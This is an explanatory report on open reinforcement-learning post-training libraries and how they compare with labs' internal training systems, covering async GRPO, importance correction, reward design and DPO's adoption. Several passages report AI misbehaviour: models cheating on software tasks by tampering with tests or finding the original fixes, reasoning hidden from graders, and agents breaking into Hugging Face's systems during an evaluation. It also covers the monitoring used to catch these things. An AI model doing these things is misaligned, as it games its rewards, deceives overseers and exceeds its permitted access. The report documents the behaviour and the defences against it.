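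Libraries can discard answers generated with weights that are too old. In the NeMo RL 0.7.0 documentation, NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* recommends starting with a maximum age of one step. NeMo RL can then use an answer from version 10 of the weights in step 10 or 11, and discards it at step 12. PRIME-RL lets generation lag by up to two steps by default. Prime Intellect's *Async* explains that this leaves time to send weights over the internet between distant machines.

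Discarding old answers is simple but may bias the training data. The answers that take longest to write are the most likely to be out of date when they arrive, and they often belong to the hardest questions. A strict age limit could therefore remove long answers more often than short ones. This would have a similar effect to the length bias in the loss, though it comes from the scheduling. Hugging Face's survey also notes that when a recipe filters its batches by whether answers are right, the remaining answers can be older than average, and a limit on the age of the whole batch won't reveal this. Hugging Face therefore argues for recording which model version produced each sample.

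### The importance ratio

Libraries can also keep the stale answers and correct their weight in the loss. The correction is an old statistical method, importance sampling. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\mu$ the model that wrote the answers. Training needs the average of some quantity $f(y)$, such as the reward, over answers from $\pi_\theta$, but it only has answers from $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ gives

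$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The old model wrote each half the time, while the current model would write A 60% of the time, so the current model's average reward is 0.6. A plain average over the old model's answers gives 0.5. Weighting A by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ and B by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ gives $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$, which matches the current model's average.

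This ratio also corrects for the training-inference mismatch, the difference between the probabilities that the inference and training engines compute with identical weights. For one token, write $\mu$ for the probability that the inference engine recorded when it chose the token. Let $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ be the probability from the same weights in the training engine, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the training engine's probability at the start of the current step. The full ratio then splits into three factors:

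$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{PPO's ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}}_{\text{staleness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{gen}}}{\mu}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.500 using version 10 of the weights. The training engine gives the same token 0.490 with version 10, 0.560 with version 11 (the start of the current step), and 0.588 after one gradient update. PPO's ratio is $0.588/0.560 = 1.05$, staleness contributes $0.560/0.490 = 1.14$, and the mismatch between the engines contributes $0.490/0.500 = 0.98$. Their product is $0.588/0.500 = 1.18$. The usual PPO and GRPO code includes only the first factor, 1.05.

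The library does not need to compute $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ because it cancels. NeMo RL multiplies the clipped GRPO objective by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, which is 1.12 here, and clips only PPO's ratio. PipelineRL instead divides by the recorded probability, so it uses a single ratio. If a library applies PPO's clip to that ratio, it may start near the edge of the clipping range for a stale token, before training has changed that token's probability.

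Recording $\mu$ as each token is written is especially important when the weights change partway through an answer. After a swap, the KV cache still contains results from the old weights, so the next token's probability matches neither version of the model. NeMo RL can optionally recompute the cache. If the cache isn't recomputed, the recorded probability is the only correct one, and the training engine couldn't reproduce it later.

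NVIDIA describes the correction as required for asynchronous GRPO, but in version 0.7.0 the user had to add it to the configuration. NVIDIA's guide to the development version, *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)*, also advises using the correction in any setting that allows stale answers.

### Why libraries truncate the ratio

The formula is exact for whole answers, but the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two engines differ by a random 1% on each token, the product over a 32,000-token answer will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about six. A few answers would then dominate the batch, and most would count for almost nothing.

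Libraries therefore commonly weight each token by its own ratio. This is an approximation because it ignores how likely the current model was to reach that point in the answer. NVIDIA states that the correction makes the gradient unbiased, but that is strictly true only when the ratio is computed over the whole answer.

Many libraries also cap the ratio, a method called truncated importance sampling (TIS). If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.03 and the current one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 10, and a cap of 5, which AReaL uses, halves the token's influence. The cap prevents a few tokens from controlling the update but adds some bias. In the two-answer example, a cap of 1.1 would reduce the estimated reward from the correct 0.6 to 0.55.

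In March 2026, verl, OAT, SLIME and MILES (a library related to SLIME) all used truncated ratios, and Open Instruct offered them as an option. verl, SLIME and MILES can also drop tokens with a negative advantage when the current model has moved too far from the one that generated them. Asynchronous GRPO runs can therefore differ in their age limit, the cap on their ratios, which tokens they drop and how they divide the loss.

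### When the engines disagree about the same weights

Even a fully synchronous run has some mismatch between the inference and training engines. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The two engines split the model differently, use different code for the same operation and process different batches, and each of these differences changes the order.

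The difference can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. The training engine then updates experts that were not used to generate it. DeepSeek reported that these sudden changes destabilized the training of its V3.2 model. To fix this, it recorded which experts were used during generation and forced the training engine to use the same ones.

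DeepSeek also found a mismatch caused by sampling settings. Many recipes use top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Suppose the allowed tokens account for 90% of the probability. The inference engine scales them up to 100%, so a token with a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.33. The training engine still uses the full vocabulary and computes 0.30, so the ratio is 0.9 even though the weights are identical. An importance ratio can't fully repair this, because it can only reweight answers that were sampled, and top-p sampling rules some answers out entirely. DeepSeek records the list of allowed tokens and applies it in training too.

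According to Hugging Face's survey, no open asynchronous library had implemented either solution as of March 2026, though a reader asked in the comments whether NVIDIA's Megatron, a training engine that several of the libraries use, already supported replaying the choice of experts. Both solutions need the inference engine to return more than the tokens and their probabilities, which means changing how it communicates with every trainer.

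*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, attributes the mismatch to rounding in the bf16 format. An older 16-bit format, fp16, keeps ten binary digits after the leading one, where bf16 keeps seven, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. Qi and colleagues reported that switching both the training and inference engines to fp16 made training more stable and improved the results with several algorithms. But fp16 covers a much narrower range of values, so trainers have to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from becoming zero. Switching to fp16 would also weaken the trick that makes weight transfers small, because more of the tiny updates would change the stored weights.

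In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different ones. The answers varied because the number of other requests the server was handling at the same time kept changing. The researchers rewrote the engine's basic operations, known as kernels, so that the order of calculation no longer depended on the other requests, and all 1,000 answers then matched.

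The same approach then made the inference and training engines agree exactly in a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems. Without any correction, training collapsed partway through. It was stable with importance weights, and equally stable without them when the engines were identical. This was one small experiment, but it separates the effect of the mismatch from the effect of staleness, because the generating model was always up to date.

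Deterministic kernels are slower. In the laboratory's test of generation speed, they took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for standard vLLM. They also don't help with stale answers, so an asynchronous run would still need the importance ratio. Identical results are harder to reach on large models because much of HybridFlow's speed came from splitting the model differently for training and generation, and each split adds up the numbers in a different order.

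## Do the libraries resemble the training systems inside frontier labs?

The resemblance varies by lab. ByteDance and Ai2 publish libraries that they have used to train their own models, so those libraries are the same as, or close to, their internal systems. MiniMax and Microsoft AI describe their systems but keep the code private. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose very little about theirs.

| Organization | Training software | Public code? | Link to released models |
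|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | verl | Yes | Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview model for Doubao-1.5-pro |
| Zhipu | SLIME | Yes | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 |
| Ai2 | Open Instruct | Yes | Tülu and OLMo |
| NVIDIA | NeMo RL | Yes | Replaced the library behind Nemotron-4-340B Instruct |
| Alibaba | ROLL | Yes | Alibaba maintains it, but its Qwen team also uses or contributes to verl |
| Ant Group | AReaL | Yes | Ant Group maintains it |
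| MiniMax | Forge | No | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| Microsoft AI | Rocket | No | MAI-Thinking-1 |
| Google | Tunix | Yes | Aimed at users of Gemma and Qwen; role in Gemini unknown |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Not disclosed | No | Unknown |

### Companies that publish their training software

verl's developers credit the library with two ByteDance models. One was a reinforcement-learning preview for Doubao-1.5-pro in January 2025, and the other was Seed-Thinking-v1.5 that April, which scored 86.7 on AIME 2024. The project's news, which runs to August 2026, mentions no newer ByteDance flagship. verl's developers also call the library "the open-source version of HybridFlow", which leaves room for a different version inside the company.

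*NeMo-RL vs Slime*, an outside researcher's comparison of the two codebases, credits SLIME with training GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, models from the Chinese company Zhipu. It counts about 565 lines of test code in SLIME and 32,661 in NeMo RL. Line counts are a crude measure, but the gap suggests that a company can train its main models with a library that has very few automated tests, presumably because it has engineers who notice when a run goes wrong, which outside users of the same code don't have.

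Ai2 gives outsiders the most to check, because it publishes its recipes as well as its code. NVIDIA, Alibaba and Ant Group each maintain a library, but that doesn't show which of their flagship models were trained with it. Alibaba's engineers work on ROLL, for example, while its Qwen team appears in verl's acknowledgements. That list has more than 30 names, including Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, Baidu and Microsoft Research, but it mixes adopters with contributors, and a single bug fix might be enough to get on it.

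### Systems that companies describe but don't release

MiniMax trained its M2.5 model with Forge. According to Hugging Face, Forge handles contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, more than 100,000 different agent setups and environments, and millions of samples a day. Meta has similarly described a system called LlamaRL, though it also publishes a separate library, TorchForge.

The most detailed account is *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), from Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that builds the company's own models. It describes how the team post-trained a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. The team wrote its own reinforcement-learning framework, Rocket, because it needed asynchronous training on several thousand GPUs and found that the available open-source frameworks didn't offer it. The paper cites three works there, on TRL, OpenRLHF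 and verl.

That is a serious criticism, but the cited papers date from 2020 and 2024, and verl has since gained a fully asynchronous mode. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also lists self-sufficiency "across the entire stack", from chips to the reinforcement-learning framework, among Microsoft AI's aims, so the company might have written Rocket even if verl had met its needs.

MAI-Thinking-1 isn't at the frontier either. In Microsoft AI's comparison, it scores 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8%. Its training is good evidence of how a well-funded company trains a strong model in 2026, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic train theirs.

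### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning and that they can reason about its safety policies through deliberative alignment. It doesn't specify the loss, the number of GPUs or the software.

Google publishes Tunix, a post-training library for its own TPU chips. Google says Tunix keeps the chips busy by collecting answers asynchronously and feeding them to the trainer through a queue. Most open libraries share this design. The announcement is for people who want to train Gemma or Qwen models and doesn't mention Gemini, so it gives no evidence about whether Gemini's training shares code with Tunix.

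The best-known figures on compute at these labs are outside estimates. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of slides for a talk dated 20 November, reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. The direction is plausible given how long models' answers have become, but nobody outside the two companies can verify the percentages.

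Outsiders also can't know whether these labs use something like GRPO, how they divide the loss, which settings they tune, or how heavily they weight safety rewards relative to rewards for solving problems. Anthropic could be running a modified copy of an open library without outsiders knowing. Comparisons between the libraries and "frontier labs" therefore rely mostly on information from Microsoft AI and the Chinese laboratories, and on a few disclosures by OpenAI.

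### Rocket and the open libraries side by side

Rocket would look familiar to anyone who has used verl:

1. A central controller hands each training question to a "problem worker".
2. The problem worker asks "rollout workers" for a group of answers. Each rollout worker calls the inference engine, runs any tools the model requests, and feeds the results back until the model finishes.
3. Depending on the task, the rollout worker grades its own answer or the problem worker grades the whole group together. The problem worker then computes the advantages.
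4. The controller filters the results and sends batches to the GPUs that train the model.
5. Those GPUs send new weights to the inference engine at regular intervals.

Microsoft AI also used open-source parts to build Rocket. Rocket's workers run on Ray, and its inference engine is SGLang, an alternative to vLLM that verl also supports. The training engine is Microsoft AI's own YOLO, which the team also uses for pretraining.

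Some fixes for the mismatch between inference and training reached frontier labs and open libraries at about the same time. Microsoft AI, like DeepSeek, replays the inference engine's choice of experts and its top-p token lists during training. Hugging Face's survey of March 2026 found neither fix in any open asynchronous library. In April, verl's developers demonstrated expert replay at a PyTorch conference. *NeMo-RL vs Slime* lists it as a feature of SLIME. In May, verl's developers released vexact, a generation engine meant to remove the mismatch entirely with deterministic kernels.

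Much of what Rocket adds deals with failure. With thousands of GPUs generating answers, some servers are likely to be crashing, hanging or slowing down at any moment. Each server tests itself and restarts if it is unhealthy, a router stops sending requests to servers that fail, and a monitor restarts the whole job if too few workers are running. Another check catches runs in which everything appears to be running but training has stopped. *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* (Challapally, 2026) similarly reports that some failures in Microsoft's Copilot work became visible only in production, although the algorithms worked as described.

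Training can also collapse. Early in the project, small numerical differences between Rocket's two engines sometimes built up until a run diverged. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the weights had been damaged long before the problem showed. Microsoft AI instead collected about a million successful answers from the failed run, trained a fresh copy of the model on them with SFT, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. A user could do the same with almost any library, but few have that many successful answers to train on.

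### Scale and the length of rollouts

Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 NVIDIA GB300 chips, 4,096 for generating answers and 768 for training. verl's developers say the library scales to "hundreds of GPUs" and models of 671 billion parameters. The table compares some of Microsoft AI's production settings with published values from the open libraries or their users.

| | Open libraries | MAI-Thinking-1 |
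|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 8 in Zeng and colleagues' runs with verl; 16 in TRL's settings based on R1 | 128 |
| Longest answer | 32,768 tokens in TRL's settings based on R1 | About 128,000 tokens |
| Oldest usable answer | 1 update in NeMo RL's recommended start; 2 in PRIME-RL | 40 updates |
| Limits on the probability ratio | 0.8 to 1.2, the usual PPO range | 0.4 to at least 2.5 |

The 40 updates come from two settings. Microsoft AI sends new weights to the inference engine every five updates and discards answers more than eight transfers old. Because long answers are the stalest, the team lowered the learning rate by a tenth at longer lengths.

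Generating 128 answers to a question is wasteful if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. Microsoft AI starts with 16 answers and drops the question unless 1 to 12 of them (5% to 80%) are right. After generating all 128, it keeps the question only if 10% to 80% are right. This serves the same purpose as DAPO's dynamic sampling, and the first check avoids most of the generation for the questions it drops.

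Agent tasks add another cost. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
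| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Competitive coding takes 34 minutes in a single turn, so tools aren't the only cause of long rollouts. Software engineering takes about 22 seconds a turn. If Microsoft AI used its usual 128 answers for a software engineering task, one question would take about 198 hours of agent time at the median duration. Running the answers in parallel would shorten the wait, but not the total GPU and sandbox time.

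### A familiar algorithm with extra controls

Microsoft AI trains with GRPO and divides the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, as DAPO does, so it avoids the length bias. It keeps GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a step that Liu and colleagues criticized.

When the team does want shorter answers, it uses an explicit penalty. An answer loses

$$0.25 \times (\text{share of answers that were right}) \times \frac{\text{length of the answer}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

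For an answer half the maximum length, the penalty is 0.1 if the model gets the question right 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 if it gets it right 10% of the time. This lets the model think for longer about hard problems. The team removes the penalty in the last stage, when answers can reach 128,000 tokens.

The largest change is to clipping. The team sets the lower limit on the probability ratio at 0.4 and the upper limit at $2.5 + k$, and adjusts $k$ between 0 and 2.5 during training based on entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. If entropy falls below a target of 0.3, $k$ rises by 0.25, which lets training raise the probability of less common tokens faster. If entropy is above the target, $k$ falls. According to *NeMo-RL vs Slime*, both libraries let users set separate upper and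 lower limits, so a user could copy the starting range. Adjusting it during training would probably take a few extra lines of code.

Microsoft AI also caps a part of the objective that PPO deliberately leaves unclipped. If a token has a negative advantage but the current model gives it 200 times its old probability, PPO multiplies the advantage by 200, which can cause a huge update. Microsoft AI caps this ratio at 50, so tokens beyond the cap no longer affect the gradient.

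The company made modest changes to a published algorithm, and it has now published those changes too. On this evidence, the libraries most closely resemble an internal stack in the algorithms they use, but the evidence comes from one company, and OpenAI or Anthropic could be using something quite different.

### Where the environments come from

An environment is the task, tools and checks that a model trains against. Libraries provide the interface for an environment, but the user supplies its content. Microsoft AI's account gives an idea of how much work supplying that content can take.

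For software engineering, the team began with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. It kept merged ones that changed both code and tests and had a linked bug report or request. A language-model agent then tried to build a working copy of each project in a container, an isolated package with everything the project needs.

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
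| Suitable requests with a linked issue | 4.87 million |
| The agent could build the project | 2.08 million |
| At least one test failed before the human fix and passed after it | 745,452 |
| The checks worked reliably in the training system | 265,617 |

About one in 380 pull requests passed the filtering. In the last stage, the team repeatedly confirmed that an empty change failed the tests and the human's fix passed them. Another agent then scored the task descriptions and rewrote poor ones, because a vague bug report forces the model to guess what the hidden tests check. The team also generated more than 150 simulated business environments with 130,000 tasks for tool use.

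The models then found ways to cheat. Some searched the internet for the original fix, some looked for it in the project's stored history, and others tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI cut off internet access or limited it to what a task needed, deleted every later change from the project's history, and restored the test files before grading. A language model reviews rollouts for further cheating, and people check the ones it flags. With a library alone, each of these cheats would have earned a reward of 1, and the reward curve would have looked good.

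A company can also draw on its own products for training environments and data that a library can't supply. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how Microsoft AI trained a coding model further in an Excel environment to teach it spreadsheet work. Microsoft AI also uses consumer Copilot conversations, with personal information filtered out, to train style.

Public alternatives are growing. BestHub's *How Alibaba’s ROCK & ROLL Enable Scalable Agentic AI Training* describes sandboxes that Alibaba built to go with ROLL, which can start by the thousand within minutes. Microsoft contributes to OpenEnv, an open standard for connecting environments to training code, and has added a technique from its research arm called ECHO. Ordinary agent training learns only from the model's own actions and ignores the environment's replies. ECHO adds a loss for predicting those replies:

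$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\text{action tokens}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\text{observation tokens})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the same kind of loss as in SFT, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The extra loss adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the necessary probabilities.

### How Microsoft AI grades helpfulness and safety

Unlike the usual reward model in the libraries, Microsoft AI's is trained by SFT to read several answers in one prompt and write a score from 1 to 5 for each. Because later scores are less reliable, the team reruns the prompt with the answers rotated until each has been first once, and uses the probability that the first answer gets a 5 as that answer's reward. A library's SFT trainer could handle the training step.

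The team combines this score with AI judges and with code that checks things like whether an answer fits in one paragraph. It found that adding the scores together wasn't enough for safety. In an audit of its own rollouts, 87.8% of the answers that broke its safety policy still got a 3 or more from the reward model. It therefore uses a gate that gives the lowest possible reward to any answer that breaks the policy, no matter how well written it is.

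In other cases, a less important reward counts only when all the answers in the group tie on the more important one. Either rule is harder for a model to exploit than the weighted sums that libraries such as TRL make easy, because an answer's polish can't make up for its harm. A user could write the gate in TRL or OpenRLHF in a line or two, but it would need a reliable safety judge. Microsoft AI's judges rely on a written policy and on prompts from human and automated attackers.

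### Specialist models merged into one

Microsoft AI trained three models with reinforcement learning, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model by SFT on answers from all three. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning answers are much longer. The team found that balancing by the number of examples mattered, and that the small token share did no harm. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

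Lambert describes this split into specialists as the main change in recipes in 2026 and dates it to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi merges its specialists by on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers. Lambert says DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models use the same method, though OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this for GPT.

The libraries have most of the pieces. TRL and verl both support on-policy distillation, and any SFT trainer can do what Microsoft AI did. The expensive part is training the specialists first, each with its own environments and graders.

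### Do graders see the chain of thought?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only the model's actions and outputs. This works only while the model writes down what it is doing. If a grader penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway.

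OpenAI therefore tries to keep its graders from scoring the reasoning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had not always succeeded. According to an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI found a limited amount of accidental grading that affected released models, fixed the reward code responsible, and found no clear evidence of damage to monitoring. A reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that they mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Because Redwood is an outside group, the review is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own assurance.

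Library users face the same risk from the start. In TRL and OpenRLHF, the reward function receives the model's whole output, which for a reasoning model includes the chain of thought. This is why TRL needs a separate function that checks only the final answer. Comparing the final answer with a known solution puts no pressure on the reasoning. But a user who sends the whole output to a language-model judge and asks whether it is honest and harmless is grading the chain of thought without having decided to. Removing the reasoning first takes very little code, but the user has to know that it matters.

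Microsoft AI rewards one feature of the reasoning on purpose. During long runs, its model began mixing foreign words into its chain of thought, and this made training unstable. The team added a reward for staying in English, where $n$ is the number of non-English words in the chain of thought:

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \max(1 - 0.005\,n,\; 0)$$

This reward counts at half weight, so a chain of thought entirely in English earns 0.5, one with 100 foreign words earns 0.25, and one with 200 or more earns nothing. The rule doesn't depend on what the reasoning is about, and readable English probably helps anyone who monitors it. The rule is a much milder intervention than a judge that scores the reasoning for good intentions. Microsoft AI's filters for reward hacking could matter more. When the team reuses old answers for SFT, it can reject samples that show cheating. If a filter relies on the written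 reasoning to detect cheating, the remaining samples will include cheating that the model didn't write down.

### Monitoring during training

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new process. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything worrying to more capable automated investigators, which check the model's actions, its reasoning and the rest of the session for signs such as data theft or unauthorized access. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

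The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If Microsoft AI's largest job needed the same share for its 4,096 generating chips, monitoring would take about 820 chips, more than the 768 that train the model.

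Monitoring in the open libraries usually means helping engineers find out why a run is slow or unstable. In July 2026, verl's developers released RL-Insight, which connects training metrics with records of what each part of the system is doing. Google built similar tracing into Tunix. Neither is designed to detect an agent trying to break out of its sandbox.

That is reasonable for someone training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The risk grows with the model's abilities and its access to tools, and verl, TRL and NeMo RL now all support agents that use tools. OpenAI's detectors would also be hard to add from outside, because they read the model's internal activity, while an inference engine normally returns only tokens and probabilities to the library.

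### Is complete post-training moving out of reach?

Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He lists monitoring, longer contexts, language-model graders and tasks that last hours or days as demands that don't show up in small experiments. He thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

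The evidence from Microsoft AI supports him. An academic group could read its paper, rebuild the GRPO changes in verl and run them on a few dozen GPUs, but it couldn't easily build 265,617 software environments, pay annotators from several vendors, or generate 128 answers to tasks that take an hour and a half each.

The libraries' developers can fairly reply that their systems have kept up in design. Like Rocket, several libraries have a central controller, Ray workers, an open inference engine and an asynchronous loop. ByteDance and Zhipu have used their published code to train models they released. Model size alone is also less of a barrier than it was. verl's developers report that in December 2025 a group called Mind Lab ran GRPO on a trillion-parameter model with 64 GPUs by training only a small LoRA adapter.

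The libraries give outsiders a training loop much like the ones companies describe. But environments, graders, human judgements and monitoring make up a growing share of the work, and few of these come with the libraries. This gap matters particularly for alignment research. An outside team can study how GRPO behaves, but it can't easily test whether a safety method still works after months of training on hour-long agent tasks, which is closer to the conditions Microsoft AI now trains under.

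## Does being in a library carry a method into deployed models?

Developers have used several of the methods in these libraries to train released models. That alone doesn't show that the libraries helped, because a company can write its own code from the paper. To find out, someone has to trace a method from its paper to a model and check whose code was used at each step. DPO is the easiest to trace because many of its early users published their recipes.

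### DPO from the paper to Olmo 3

| Date | Paper, library or model | Whose code ran DPO |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The DPO paper | The researchers' own |
| By October 2023 | TRL 0.5.0 adds DPOTrainer | TRL |
| October 2023 | Zephyr 7B, from Hugging Face | TRL |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2, up to 70B, from Ai2 | Ai2's own trainer |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, from Mistral AI | Unknown |
| April 2024 | Llama 3, from Meta | Unknown |
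| November 2024 | Tülu 3, eventually up to 405B, from Ai2 | Ai2's Open Instruct |
| Late 2025 | Olmo 3, from Ai2 | Ai2's Open Instruct |

Zephyr is the clearest case of a library's trainer producing a well-known model, but some of the people who made the model had also built the trainer. TRL's release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, credit DPOTrainer mainly to a contributor with the username kashif, presumably Kashif Rasul. Rasul and Leandro von Werra, TRL's first-listed developer, both worked on Zephyr.

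In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B and ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They used the best-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times its size, scored 6.86.

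In the lecture slides *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) calls Zephyr the first DPO model to attract wide attention, more than four months after the DPO paper. He says the unusually low learning rate that later became standard, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, came from Zephyr. The DPO paper had claimed that the method needed almost no tuning, but the learning rate evidently mattered a great deal for chat models.

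Training Zephyr with DPO, an alignment method, did not make it safer. Tunstall and colleagues write that they aimed at helpfulness and left harmful outputs for later work. Ai2 then tested Zephyr on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier judged 64% of its outputs toxic, compared with 0.5% for Ai2's own 7B DPO model. Both teams ran DPO on versions of UltraFeedback with similar settings, so the difference probably comes from the base models and the SFT data. Knowing that a developer used DPO is therefore little help in predicting how the finished model behaves.

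Ai2's model was part of the Tülu 2 family, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team followed Zephyr's recipe and was surprised that its settings still worked at 70 billion parameters. DPO raised the 70B model's MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. But the model's score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the training data were almost entirely in English.

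Tülu 2 did not use TRL's DPO trainer. Its Hugging Face model card describes a trainer written in JAX, Google's numerical software, on top of a small codebase called EasyLM. Ai2 had access to Google's TPU chips and trained the 70B model on 512 TPU cores in about seven days. Ivison and colleagues say they chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". Ai2 took the dataset, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data from Hugging Face, but wrote its own code. Ai2 also had Lambert, an author of both papers.

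The evidence is thinner for the models from larger companies that came next. Phan's *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, a company blog post, lists Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 as models whose developers used DPO, but it is a second-hand account and doesn't mention whose code either company ran. Both companies had the engineers to write a four-line loss into their own training software, so TRL's trainer would have saved them little work.

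Ai2 provides much better evidence for its Tülu 3 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a separate download for each training stage, so anyone can compare the 8B, 70B and 405B models before DPO, after DPO and after the final RLVR stage. It also names Open Instruct as the training code. Few other developers publish enough to show both that DPO changed a released model and which software ran the DPO training.

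### What DPO still needed in 2025

By the time Ai2 trained Olmo 3, DPO was more than two years old and had a mature trainer in TRL. Geng, a researcher on the project, had a new result about preference data. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how that result got into the model and shows that much of the work lay outside the trainer.

The experiment tested whether DPO needs good answers or only a clear difference between two answers. The starting model solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. A 3B Llama model that solved 75.7% wrote the chosen answers, and a 1B model that solved 44.4% wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the starting model's score to 70.3%. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%, although neither model that wrote the answers was better than the starting model. This result allows a cheaper recipe. The Tülu 3 recipe collected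 answers from 22 models and paid for GPT-4o to judge them, whereas the new recipe took answers from two small Qwen models and assumed that the larger one's were better.

Olmo 3's final recipe combined the two ideas. The team put weak models into the pool of answers that a judge scored, took the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs selected by model size alone. Before that worked, they had to deal with several problems that the research had not covered:

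- Some versions of the model introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.
- The model scored better on tests of made-up facts but seemed to make up more in ordinary use, which the team traced to a bias in answer length.
- An SFT model that scored worse than another could become much the better of the two after DPO, so the team couldn't choose the best model at each stage separately.
- A fault at larger scale showed up in the training loss, and fixing it took changes to the network settings, to how the software split the model across GPUs, and to the model's calculations.

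A DPO trainer solves none of the first three problems. The last is the kind a library should help with, but it appeared only at a scale that few library users reach.

### Was DPO better, or easier to run?

In 2024 several groups compared DPO with PPO directly. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the results are dated, but they help explain why DPO spread.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, began with a theoretical argument. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities for answers 1 and 2. DPO's loss is then

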